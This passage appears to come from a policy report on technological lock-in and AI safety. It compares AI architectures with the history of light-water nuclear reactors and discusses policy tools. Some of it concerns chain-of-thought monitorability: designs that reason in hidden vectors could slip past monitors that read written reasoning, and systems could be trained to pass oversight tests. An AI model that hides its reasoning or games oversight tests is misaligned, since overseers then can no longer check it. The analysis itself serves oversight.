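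So losing tools seems to make safety work slower and more expensive without blocking it permanently. But the switching cost falls mainly on safety researchers, so a developer comparing two designs has little reason to count it. Chain-of-thought monitors would mostly keep working after a change of design, because they read text and do not depend on which layers produced it.

### Designs and properties

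Lock-in to a design means that developers keep using particular components, such as softmax attention. Lock-in to a property means that something stays true of their systems whatever the components are, for instance that long reasoning has to pass through words people can read. The two can come apart in both directions:

| Change | Does it keep the transformer? | Does it keep long reasoning in readable words? |
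| --- | --- | --- |
| K3's hybrid attention | Partly | Yes, as far as the architecture is concerned |
| Running the layers twice | Yes | Mostly |
| Coconut | Yes | No |
| More reinforcement learning | Yes | Not necessarily |

Keeping the transformer is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for keeping readable reasoning. Lock-in may also discourage readable designs more than opaque ones. Coconut's training starts from written reasoning and gradually replaces it with hidden reasoning, so a developer can keep most of an existing model. Weight sparsity, which makes a model easier to read, requires training a new one with far more computation.

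*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) argues that this kind of safety case requires leading AIs to "keep looking like LLMs" with monitorable reasoning. Requiring monitorable reasoning is reasonable, but requiring a particular architecture would be too strict. Even the requirement for monitorable reasoning needs careful wording. Korbak and colleagues warn that an absolute promise to leave written reasoning alone might rule out better safety methods, such as training models to reason in safer ways. Overseers need to be able to tell what a system is doing, and written reasoning is currently one of the best ways to do that.

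No single measurement shows whether a change of design would make AI safer. Developers can use a model's depth as a warning before training, but depth doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. Tests of the finished model detect those effects, but only late in development. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to report both measurements, with outside checks, and to publish how they would trade monitorability against performance. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also recommends publishing evaluations in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026).

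### A cheaper design that reasons without words

If a new design did the same work as a transformer for 30% less but reasoned entirely in hidden vectors, a laboratory that spends $10 billion a year on computation would save $3 billion a year by switching. The cost of proving that the design works would do little to deter the laboratory, because even a 10% chance of success gives an expected first-year saving of $300 million, enough to pay for the large-scale test assumed earlier. Once rivals had switched, a laboratory that refused would have computing costs 43% higher than theirs for the same work.

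The laboratory could look for a version that writes out its intermediate results. This would work only if those results could return to the start of the network solely as text. If the hidden vectors could return too, the text might be only a commentary on the reasoning. Suppose the readable version costs $9 billion a year, because most of the saving came from not writing out intermediate results. A rule protecting the transformer would then cost the laboratory $3 billion a year, while a rule protecting readable reasoning would cost $2 billion and leave the laboratory free to change the architecture.

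Whether the protection is worth $2 billion depends on how much damage monitoring prevents. If monitoring cuts the yearly chance of a $20 billion accident from 20% to 5%, it is worth $3 billion a year to society. But if the laboratory would have to pay only a tenth of the damage, monitoring is worth $300 million a year to the laboratory, which would save money by choosing the wordless version. The harm would then result from how easily the laboratory could switch designs, not from lock-in.

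If nobody could make the design readable, protecting the property would mean giving up the whole $3 billion saving, which equals the value of the protection in this example. The decision would then depend on the chance and cost of an accident, and nobody can estimate either well.

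## Light-water reactors as a precedent

Most of the world's nuclear power reactors use ordinary water both to cool the fuel and to sustain the chain reaction. Some economists think this design beat a safer or cheaper one mainly because the US Navy chose it for submarines. People who want AI systems that are easier to interpret or verify make a similar complaint, so it matters how accurate the nuclear account is and how closely the case resembles AI.

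### Coolants and moderators

When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases heat and a few fast neutrons, which can split other nuclei. Slow neutrons are much more likely to split uranium-235, the form that keeps the reaction going. Most reactors therefore contain a moderator, a material that slows neutrons as they bounce off its nuclei. They also need a coolant to carry the heat away, usually to make steam for a turbine.

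Ordinary water, which engineers call light water, can do both jobs. A neutron weighs about as much as a hydrogen nucleus, so it loses a lot of energy when the two collide, and about 18 collisions slow it enough. But light water also absorbs neutrons. Hackaday's *Atoms for Peace* (2024) explains that light-water reactors make up for this with enriched uranium, which contains up to 5% uranium-235 instead of the natural 0.7%. In heavy water, each hydrogen nucleus has an extra neutron. Slowing a neutron takes about 25 collisions in heavy water and about 115 in graphite, but both materials absorb so few neutrons that a reactor can run on natural uranium.

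| Type | Moderator | Coolant | Usual fuel | Main early developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light-water | Light water | Light water | Enriched uranium | United States |
| Heavy-water | Heavy water | Usually heavy water | Natural uranium | Canada |
| Gas-graphite | Graphite | Carbon dioxide | Natural uranium at first | Britain and France |

Light-water reactors come in two main versions. A pressurised-water reactor keeps its water liquid under high pressure and uses it to boil a second supply. A boiling-water reactor makes steam directly in the core.

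A country's weapons programme partly determined which reactors it could build. The United States already had enrichment plants, which it had used to make bombs. Britain had none when it began designing reactors, and the United States refused to export enriched uranium, according to Works in Progress' *Why British nuclear flopped*. Britain therefore developed the Magnox, a gas-graphite reactor that could produce both plutonium and electricity.

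### From submarines to power stations

*Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) is the best-known account of how light-water reactors came to dominate. Cowan, the economist who also applied the bandit model to technologies of unknown merit, describes a field with many options and little evidence. A 1957 evaluation he cites covered seven types of reactor.

The US Navy had by then chosen pressurised light water for its submarine reactors, which need no air and can therefore run under water for weeks. Cowan notes that Hyman Rickover, the officer in charge of the navy's reactor programme, made the choice before some studies of the alternatives were finished. The navy also tried a sodium-cooled reactor in the submarine Seawolf. John Lindberg, writing in Nuclear Engineering International, says sodium had better characteristics in principle but was less reliable, so the navy standardised on pressurised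 water.

The first large American nuclear power station came out of the same programme. When the government threatened to stop work on a reactor for aircraft carriers, Rickover proposed a civilian plant as a fallback, because it would teach his engineers much of what they needed for a future carrier. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran American nuclear research, wanted more research first but lost the argument. The plant opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957, with a pressurised-water reactor built by Westinghouse. By the end of 1960 the navy had launched 13 nuclear ships and was building 33 more. Westinghouse and General Electric (GE), the navy's two main reactor suppliers, had finished or started eight power reactors in the United States and Europe.

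In Europe, gas-graphite reactors were initially ahead of light water. Britain opened its first Magnox station in 1956, and by 1965 it had built more nuclear power stations than the United States, the Soviet Union and France combined. France had its own gas-graphite design and hoped that Euratom, the European atomic energy community founded in the late 1950s, would spread it across the continent. But the American government subsidized European plants only if they used reactor types already tested in the United States, which helped GE, Westinghouse and their European partners.

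In 1963 GE sold a boiling-water plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, on a turnkey contract, which fixed the price in advance and required GE to pay for any overrun. GE promised electricity at 4 mills (thousandths of a dollar) per kilowatt-hour, 60% below the AEC's figure from the year before. Westinghouse made similar offers. By mid-1966 the two companies had sold 13 such plants, or 14 counting one with a capped price. They lost a lot of money on them, according to *Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016), a contractor's report for the US Department of Energy.

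This is the kind of subsidy from a technology's owner that Liebowitz and Margolis had in mind. But such subsidies favour the design with the richest sponsor, and Gillespie and colleagues say that GE and Westinghouse could bear losses that other potential suppliers could not. Their willingness to lose money shows that they expected light-water reactors to become profitable, but it is weak evidence that the design was better than the alternatives.

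Utilities ordered another 44 plants over the next year and a half, without fixed prices. They had almost no experience to go on. In 1968 the largest light-water plant that had run for at least a year produced 200 megawatts, while the average plant ordered that year was to produce 926. By the time the first full-scale plants of both types were running, utilities had ordered 70,000 megawatts of capacity. According to Cowan, American utilities were encouraged when Europeans gave up gas-graphite reactors for light water, and Europeans were encouraged by the American orders, though neither had yet run a light-water reactor at full size.

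### Did a better reactor lose?

Cowan defines the superior technology as the one that would bring the greatest net benefit if it were the one to survive. Judging this would require knowing how gas-graphite or heavy-water reactors would have turned out after decades as the world's main design. Cowan believes light water was inferior but admits that nobody can prove it.

The main safety argument for the rival designs concerns what happens after a reactor shuts down. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps giving off heat. A reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power still produces about 200 megawatts just after shutdown, enough to boil away nearly 90 kilograms of water a second at atmospheric pressure. If a light-water reactor loses its cooling water, the fuel can melt within hours, as about half of it did at Three Mile Island in 1979. In gas-cooled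 reactors, the carbon dioxide coolant cannot boil away, and the heavy graphite core heats up slowly, which gives operators more time. In sodium-cooled reactors, the coolant stays liquid without high pressure, so a leak does not make it boil.

But each of these designs has its own dangers. Sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water. An air-cooled graphite reactor at Windscale in England caught fire in 1957, and the reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 used graphite as its moderator and water as its coolant. In a light-water reactor, the water is also the moderator, so losing it stops the chain reaction. Some rival design would plausibly have been safer, but comparing actual accident rates would require large fleets of each type, and the rivals never had them.

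The early cost estimates give little support to the claim that a cheaper design lost. A 1954 summary of American studies put boiling water lowest, at 6.4 mills per kilowatt-hour, followed by a fast breeder (a reactor that makes new fuel as it runs) at 6.5 and pressurised water at 6.8. A sodium-cooled graphite reactor came last at 10.3. According to the summary, even the difference between 6.4 and 10.3 might be within the margin of error. Cowan also notes that some estimates for water reactors assumed relatively small plants, which probably raised their estimated costs, because people expected larger plants to produce cheaper electricity. People therefore had no reliable way of knowing which reactor would be cheapest, but the 1954 estimates would have led them to pick light water.

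From 1955 the AEC helped utilities build demonstration plants of several reactor types, including rivals to light water. Gillespie and colleagues conclude that the rivals failed in the United States mainly because light water proved the most economical and reliable.

| Design | Demonstration plant and year of completion | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Graphite moderator, sodium coolant | Hallam, 1962 | Equipment failures; the AEC gave up on the design in 1964 |
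| Organic liquid as moderator and coolant | Piqua, 1963 | Long delay in starting; the AEC ended support in 1963 |
| Sodium-cooled fast breeder | Fermi 1, 1963 | Core meltdown in 1966 |
| Heavy water | Carolinas-Virginia, 1963 | Delays and operating problems |
| Graphite moderator, gas coolant | Peach Bottom, 1967 | Finished four years after GE's first turnkey sale |
| Light water with extra heating of the steam | Pathfinder | Never entered commercial service |

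These failures are evidence against Cowan's view, but light water had a head start. Thirteen experimental power reactors had started up in the United States by the end of 1957. Seven were ordinary light-water reactors, and none was a gas-graphite or heavy-water reactor like those Britain and Canada were developing. By the time the rival designs reached the demonstration stage, the navy had been using light-water reactors for years. Some of the failed plants were also poor tests of their designs. Hallam's engineers substantially changed the design of a successful small experiment, and the changes caused the plant's failures. Giving up on a type of reactor after one bad plant is the kind of premature stopping that can occur in Cowan's bandit model.

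Britain provides a second test. In 1965 it chose the advanced gas-cooled reactor (AGR), an improved Magnox that ran hotter and used enriched uranium. The government gave the first contract, for Dungeness B in Kent, to a nearly defunct company that had not expected to win. The boilers did not fit in their space, a key supplier went bankrupt, and then the company itself collapsed. The first of the station's two reactors started in 1983, 13 years late and four times over budget.

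Works in Progress blames much of the trouble with Britain's gas-graphite reactors on management rather than the choice of technology. Several groups of companies built the early advanced gas-cooled reactors (AGRs) to different designs and solved the same problems separately. After the government merged the groups, the last two stations took eight years each to build, and one, Heysham 2, came within 5% of its original estimate. Cowan reports that from the mid-1980s AGRs were more reliable than other reactors.

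Management also makes the heavy-water record hard to interpret. Up to 1987, heavy-water reactors had run for a larger share of the time than light-water ones, partly because operators can refuel them without shutting them down. But many were also run by a single experienced Canadian utility, Ontario Hydro. Light water looks much better when the results are averaged by country, because Belgium and Sweden ran their light-water plants extremely well, but heavy water still comes out ahead.

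Early events therefore had a large effect, but nobody has shown that they led to a worse reactor. The choice of design is at most second-degree path dependence in Liebowitz and Margolis's terms, since nobody in 1963 knew enough to pick a better one. It is harder to excuse utilities for ordering so many plants, and such large ones, because they could have waited for results from the first full-scale plants, whatever type of reactor they preferred. American plants completed after 1985 cost on average more than three times as much as earlier ones, and by then it was far too late to reduce the orders.

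### How long it takes to leave

On 4 March 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) authorised a construction permit for a sodium-cooled reactor that TerraPower plans to build at Kemmerer, Wyoming. It was the first non-light-water reactor the NRC had approved in more than 40 years (NRC, 2026). The plant will produce 345 megawatts, or up to 500 for short periods by drawing on stored energy. TerraPower still needs a separate licence to operate it.

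The first reactor to generate electricity, an American experiment of 1951, was also sodium-cooled, so the idea had been available for 75 years. Reviewing TerraPower's application took up little of that time. The company applied in March 2024, and the regulator's staff finished the technical review in less than 18 months.

For most of those decades there was no application to review, because hardly anyone was developing or buying such reactors. The National Academies' *Summary of Historical and Lessons-Learned Factors* reports that in 1998 the Department of Energy spent essentially nothing on reactor research, apart from about $12 million for university reactors. The department's main activities included decommissioning EBR-II, the country's experimental sodium-cooled breeder. Surveyed utility executives also rejected every radical departure from proven technology and asked for simpler light-water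 plants, according to Vine's *Abridged History of Reactor and Fuel Cycle Technologies Development*.

Their caution made commercial sense. *Deployment of Advanced Nuclear Energy Systems* (2018), a report from EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, puts the cost of demonstrating a new reactor technology in the billions of dollars. An established design's advantage from experience may be smaller than that. Cowan cites an estimate that completing a first plant cut the cost of later ones by 12%, and completing a second cut it by a further 4%. On those figures, a rival design could gain most of the same savings after two plants, but someone would have to pay for those plants first.

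The 40-year gap also makes light water's hold on the industry look stronger than it was, because US utilities were buying so few reactors of any kind that they had few chances to change the design. They cancelled all nine plants they ordered between 1975 and 2000, and Kemmerer was the first commercial reactor of any type to get a construction permit in nearly a decade. Utilities had many chances between 1963 and 1975, when they ordered nearly every plant in the present fleet, but they knew least about the alternatives then, which makes this a particularly severe case of the Collingridge dilemma.

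### Comparing reactors with AI

Collingridge listed four marks of an inflexible technology: long lead times, large units, capital intensity and dependence on dedicated infrastructure. Light-water reactors have all four. Large transformers share some of them, but usually to a lesser degree.

Reactors and AI models differ most in their lead times. Oyster Creek took six years from order to operation, and American plants completed after 1975 took on average more than twice as long to build as earlier ones. Moonshot went from a test of its hybrid design to a leading model in nine months, and MiniMax abandoned full attention about eight months after returning to it. New chips take two to three years to develop, so a model design that needs its own chips would take longer, though still less time than a reactor.

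Large units are a problem because each buyer makes few decisions and each mistake is expensive. About half of the American utilities that bought reactors bought only one, so they could not apply what they had learned. An AI laboratory trains many models and can also increase scale in larger steps. Moonshot's K3 was almost 60 times as large as its test model, while the reactors ordered in 1968 were less than five times as large as the biggest one with a year of operating experience. If K3 had failed, Moonshot would have lost months and a great deal of money, but it would not have been left with a defective machine for decades.

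Nuclear power and AI both need enormous amounts of capital, but AI companies can redirect more of theirs. Nobody can convert a light-water plant into a gas-cooled one, and many American plants will probably run for 60 years. AI companies write off their chips over about six years, and those chips already run both transformers and hybrid models.

The two industries are more alike in their infrastructure. Light-water reactors depend on enrichment plants, fuel factories and trained operators, much as transformers depend on kernels, matrix units and engineers who know how to train them. Lindberg points out that the dominant reactor even affects what people regard as a resource. The industry treats 96% of spent fuel as waste, although other types of reactor could use it. Similarly, the matrix units on a GPU are of little use to a spiking network. But each industry also has some general-purpose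 infrastructure. A sodium-cooled plant can feed the same grid as a light-water one, and a data centre can house many kinds of chip.

State sponsorship is a weaker parallel. The AEC spent $12.7 billion, in 2010 dollars, on civilian reactor research between 1954 and 1972, and the navy paid for much of light water's early development. No government picked the transformer, which Google researchers designed and many companies adopted after their own tests. The nearest equivalent to the submarine is the video game, since demand for graphics funded the chips that later favoured neural networks. In both cases, equipment developed for another purpose gave some designs a head start. Companies based their choice of the transformer on far more trials than one admiral did when he chose light water, but those trials were not independent, because the companies used similar chips and copied one another.

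The American government also limited what reactor owners would have to pay after an accident. GE and Westinghouse had told Congress that they would not sell commercial reactors without such protection, which the Price-Anderson Act provided in 1957. The law made it easier to build any reactor, but it probably weakened the commercial case for a safer one, because an owner gains less from preventing an accident if others will pay for most of the damage. An AI laboratory would likewise have less incentive to prevent accidents if it had to pay for only a tenth of the damage it caused.

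Regulation currently makes reactors much harder to change than AI models. Lindberg argues that nuclear rules developed alongside light-water reactors, and that other designs have particular difficulty satisfying the detailed American rules. The quick review of the Kemmerer reactor suggests that a regulator can adapt when it wants to. AI developers do not need a licence for each new architecture, and Moonshot could release K3 without seeking approval for its attention layers. A safety rule that referred specifically to transformers could create the same obstacle for other AI architectures.

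Testing is also much cheaper in AI. The full-scale comparison estimated earlier at roughly $300 million would cost far less than a demonstration reactor, which costs billions. But small tests have given misleading results in both fields. The sodium-cooled graphite reactor worked as a small experiment but failed at Hallam, and MiniMax's hybrid matched full attention on standard tests but fell behind at larger scale. AI developers discover such failures sooner and lose less, which may be the most important difference between the two cases.

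The comparison works better for some AI designs than for others. A hybrid model is like an improved light-water reactor, because it can use most of the existing equipment and the developer gets the savings. A weight-sparse transformer is more like the plant at Kemmerer, because it would work best with chips designed for it and outsiders would get much of the benefit. Utilities wanted cheap, reliable electricity, and for decades they saw no reason to pay extra for a different reactor. Companies that buy AI to write code or answer customers may see as little reason to pay for a model that outsiders can inspect.

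## How a technology can be kept open or unlocked

Dominant technologies sometimes lose their position. Cowan and Hulten (1996), in *Escaping Lock-in*, listed six things that can help displace them: a crisis in the old technology, regulation, a technological breakthrough, a change in tastes, niche markets and new scientific results. They studied the electric car and were fairly pessimistic about a rapid move away from petrol engines, but thought regulation could create enough niche markets for electric cars to start improving through use.

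They were right on both counts. By 2024 more than a fifth of new cars sold worldwide were electric or plug-in hybrids, but reaching that share had taken 28 years.

| Factor | What happened with electric cars | What it might be in AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crisis in the old technology | Very little; petrol engines kept working, though an emissions scandal hurt diesel in 2015 | More scale stops bringing gains, or people blame a serious accident on opaque models |
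| Regulation | California's zero-emission rule of 1990, then emission limits and sales quotas elsewhere | A rule that overseers must be able to check certain systems |
| Breakthrough | Lithium-ion batteries, whose price fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2024 | A design that matches transformers with far less computation |
| Niche markets | Expensive sports cars, city buses and taxis | Very long texts, or control of power grids |
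| Changed tastes | Some buyers came to prefer quiet, quick or cleaner cars | Customers ask for models they can inspect |
| New scientific results | Climate research strengthened the case for regulation | A rival design overtakes transformers in a large test |

In 1990, well before batteries were good enough, California required that zero-emission cars make up 2% of the largest carmakers' sales in the state in 1998 and 10% in 2003. *Public policy industrial innovation and the zero emission vehicle* cites a study, discussed by experts at the state's hearings, according to which drivers would have to replace a lead-acid battery pack every 15 months, at $3,000 to $4,000 each time. In 1996 California dropped the targets for the years before 2003. The better battery, lithium-ion, came from consumer electronics, where makers of cameras and laptops had paid for its early development. Cowan and Hulten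 had stressed that links between industries can help keep a technology locked in. Here such a link helped to end the lock-in, much as demand for video games paid for the chips that neural networks needed.

Breakthroughs and niches have already weakened the commitment to full attention in AI, because developers of long-text models save money by using alternatives. They are less likely to be enough to get designs that outsiders can inspect adopted. Cowan and Kline (1996) explain in *The Implications of Potential “Lock-In” in Markets for Renewable Energy* that later users of a technology have no market through which to repay the first users for developing it. Many people who would benefit from a safer design may never buy it, so regulation or customers who insist on inspection would probably have to provide the missing incentive.

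Some lock-in ends quickly once a government sets a date. Cowan and Kline mention that Sweden switched to driving on the right in a single day, and that railways in the southern United States changed the gauge of 14,000 miles of track in a weekend. In both cases the alternative was ready and people only had to switch at the same time. Even if every AI laboratory agreed to adopt weight-sparse transformers, the design would still need at least 100 times as much computation as ordinary transformers.

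### Acting early without knowing which option is better

In 1987 Paul David pointed out that a government trying to help an alternative can change the outcome with a small push only in the early stages, when it knows least about which option deserves support. In Arthur's model, the subsidy needed to rescue B grew as A pulled ahead. The Collingridge dilemma concerns harms that nobody can foresee, whereas David's problem arises even if everyone knows what they want from a technology, as long as they can't tell which version will provide it.

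David suggested delaying the market's commitment until people knew more. Cabral and Kretschmer's *Standards battles and public policy* extends Arthur's model to find when this is good advice. In their version, more than half of adopters naturally prefer the better option, but the authority doesn't know which option that is. It can intervene once, by subsidising some adoptions or making them itself.

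Suppose that 60% of adopters prefer the better option, and that the market locks in when either option gets five adoptions ahead. These are invented numbers, but they show how the model works:

| What the authority does | Chance that the better option wins |
| --- | --- |
| Picks one at the start and makes it win | 50% |
| Nothing | 88% |
| Waits until one is four ahead, then buys two of the other | 92% |
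| Waits until one is four ahead, then buys four of the other | 88% |

The best policy is to halve the leader's lead. The leader is probably ahead for a good reason, so cancelling its whole lead discards what earlier choices revealed. Halving it gives the other option another chance without ignoring that evidence.

This result applies to an authority that cares only about the long run. One that cares only about today's users should support the leader, because more people benefit when the largest network grows. For an authority that cares about both, Cabral and Kretschmer think it may be best not to intervene. Their example is mobile phones in the 1990s, when the European Commission imposed a standard early and the American regulator left the choice to the market. Phones spread faster in Europe at first, and roaming worked better. But those advantages faded, and the rival standards of the next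 generation both used CDMA, the technology that had won in the United States.

The model supports keeping several AI designs available instead of choosing one, at least where the choice will last. But in the model, people's purchases reveal which option is better. Companies' choices among AI designs reveal which is cheapest or most capable, and very little about which is easiest for outsiders to check. An authority that delays its choice will learn about safety only if somebody measures it in the meantime.

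### Cheaper experiments

Hooker's remedy for the hardware lottery is to make it cheaper and quicker to try new combinations of chips, software and algorithms. She suggests several tools:

- chips whose circuits users can rearrange after manufacture
- programming languages in which a researcher describes an operation and leaves the details of the chip to a compiler, the program that translates code into the chip's instructions
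- software that tunes a program automatically for whichever chip it runs on
- tools that tell researchers which hardware would suit their algorithm

Some tools for keeping hardware choices open already exist. Reconfigurable chips have been on sale for decades, though Hooker says that programming even simple algorithms on them is still painful. JAX code is largely portable between GPUs and TPUs.

Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg, in Computer Architecture Today, favor making the successful chips more general. They cite the GPU as a precedent, since Nvidia had made it programmable enough for scientific computing before AlexNet was trained on GPUs. They also point to YouTube's video chip, whose designers built into the hardware only the computationally demanding parts of the work that seldom change.

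The main objection to flexibility is that it reduces speed. Suppose a chip maker gave up a tenth of the H100's matrix speed to double the speed of its general-purpose units. A model that can't use the matrix units would then match a transformer's speed if it needed 27% as many operations, instead of 12%. But matrix multiplication would take 11% longer for everyone else, and nearly all customers run transformers, so no chip maker has a good commercial reason to make this change. Better compilers wouldn't slow existing customers' work, so they seem the easier place to start.

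### Public computing time

Even with better tools, someone still has to pay for a test at scale, which cost nearly $300 million in the earlier example. A government could provide the computing time on condition that researchers publish their results, including the failures. No single laboratory would then have to pay for knowledge that all its competitors could use.

Governments already give researchers access to computers for AI. The United States started a pilot of its National AI Research Resource in 2024, and Britain's Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, all of Isambard-AI could complete a training run the size of DeepSeek V3-Base's in about 22 days. A run large enough for design B to catch up with the transformer would take 18 months, and researchers would need a second run of the same size for the comparison. Researchers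 can therefore learn a lot about new designs on existing public machines, but these machines are too small for a convincing test at the frontier.

The people who allocate computing time may also be unfair to unfamiliar approaches by preferring proposals that resemble past successes. Because these machines consist of GPUs, a spiking network would be at the same disadvantage on them as anywhere else.

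### Funding rival designs

Grants can fund work on a design after early failures that would make a company give up. In the earlier bandit example, a more patient developer was much less likely to abandon the better option. ARIA and LawZero already fund alternatives on a small scale.

Cowan and Kline don't think that policy has to pick one technology, which is their answer to the usual objection that governments are bad at picking winners. They agree that governments know no more than companies about which technology is best. Ten designs that each have an independent 10% chance of working give a 65% chance that at least one will. Ten versions of the same idea would probably fail together, so a funder should prefer designs that differ in their assumptions. Nobody can fund everything, so choosing ten still requires some judgement about which ideas are promising.

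### Purchase commitments

Unlike a grant, which funds the attempt, a government purchase commitment pays only if the technology works. A laboratory that spent $300 million testing an approach with a 10% chance of producing a verifiable system would break even on average if success brought $3 billion in profit from government contracts.

The clearest example is from medicine, where a group of donors launched a $1.5 billion commitment in 2009 to help buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Verifiable AI has no well-known commitment of this size. Ordinary purchases can also keep a struggling product in production. Cabral and Kretschmer describe how the US Air Force ordered about 60 tanker aircraft based on the DC-10 airliner in the 1970s, when most people expected it to choose Boeing. The order extended the DC-10 programme.

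A protected market does not necessarily lead to wider adoption. Cowan and Kline say that its users must press producers for improvements, and that producers must look for customers outside it. *Learning to shield*, which examines policies for electric vehicles and high-need drugs, concludes that regulators have to learn how broad, strong and long-lasting the protection should be.

The main danger is that the buyer has unusual needs, as the US Navy did when it chose a reactor for submarines. A defence ministry that bought verified AI for drones might give an early lead to methods of little use in hospitals.

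### Rules about properties

Rules can create lock-in as well as end it. Suppose a law required developers to record every word of a model's reasoning and have a monitor read it. This would make sense for most of today's models, but it would outlaw a system that proved each action safe without writing out any reasoning, however well the proofs worked. Auditors and software companies would build businesses around reading the records and would have reason to oppose any change. Unruh (2000) argues in *Understanding carbon lock-in* that fossil fuels became locked in through this kind of interaction between a technology and the institutions that govern it. Diamond makes a more general objection in *Against the man of system*, quoting former Google chairman Eric Schmidt's claim that regulation "essentially defines a path to follow".

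A rule can mostly avoid locking in one technology by requiring a result and leaving the method open. For example, before an AI system may control a power grid, its developer might have to show that overseers catch at least 95% of the dangerous actions that independent examiners plant in a test. A transformer could pass with a monitor that reads its reasoning, and another system with a formal verifier. The law would not have to change if someone invented a better method.

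Rules tied to features of current models can also miss dangerous models that work differently. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A new kind of model that reached the same abilities with a tenth of the computation could fall below that threshold. The European Commission can change the threshold, but it would first have to notice that such models were falling below it.

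California's rule for cars limited emissions and did not specify what should power the car. In the 1990s, however, only battery cars had much chance of meeting it, so in practice the rule favoured one design. It also strengthened a battery supplier, Ovonic. Eisler (2021), in *Public policy industrial innovation and the zero emission vehicle*, describes how GM and Toyota both wanted Ovonic's battery, and tried to control the technology as much as develop it, because they feared that Ovonic would dominate the new market. If only one company could verify AI systems, a strict rule might give it similar power. Regulators could reduce this risk by applying the rule to a few dangerous uses first and extending it as more methods meet it.

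A rule about a property works only as well as the test for that property, and good tests are hard to design. Dangers planted for a test may be easier to catch than real ones, and developers may train their systems to pass the test. An inspector can easily check whether a model has a particular design, however, which makes rules about designs tempting even when they are worse.

### Speeding up the wrong things

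Most of these measures would also help people who only want a cheaper or more capable model. A compiler that speeds up weight-sparse transformers could also speed up Coconut, which reasons in hidden vectors. Because companies adopt methods that save money more readily than methods that improve safety, cheaper exploration might speed up capabilities more than safety. Switching costs may even be helping to keep reasoning readable for now, by making designs that reason without words more expensive to develop.

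In 2022, Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues answered this kind of objection with a proposal they called differential technology development. They argue that governments should influence the order in which technologies arrive by delaying those that increase risk and speeding up those that reduce it. The risk-reducing ones include safety technologies, which make a risky technology less harmful; defensive technologies, which protect people from it; and substitutes, which do the same job with less risk. In AI, a monitor would be a safety technology, formally verified software would be a defensive technology, and an efficient model that people can inspect would be a substitute.

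Suppose that general support for AI research brings a dangerous model forward by 12 months and the tools for checking it by six. If the model would have arrived before the tools anyway, the period when people have the model but not the tools becomes six months longer. If the same money went mainly to the tools, it might bring them forward by 12 months and the model by three, making that period nine months shorter than it would have been with no support.

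Funders can attach conditions to grants, purchases and public computing time. A government could reserve its computers for designs with a specific safety benefit and require developers to measure that benefit at each scale. Conditions work less well for chips and compilers, because anyone can use them for any purpose once they are on sale.

It also brings back David's difficulty, since funders would have to judge early on which technologies will reduce risk. Faster programs for sparse networks might lead to models that people can understand, or they might just make opaque models cheaper to run.
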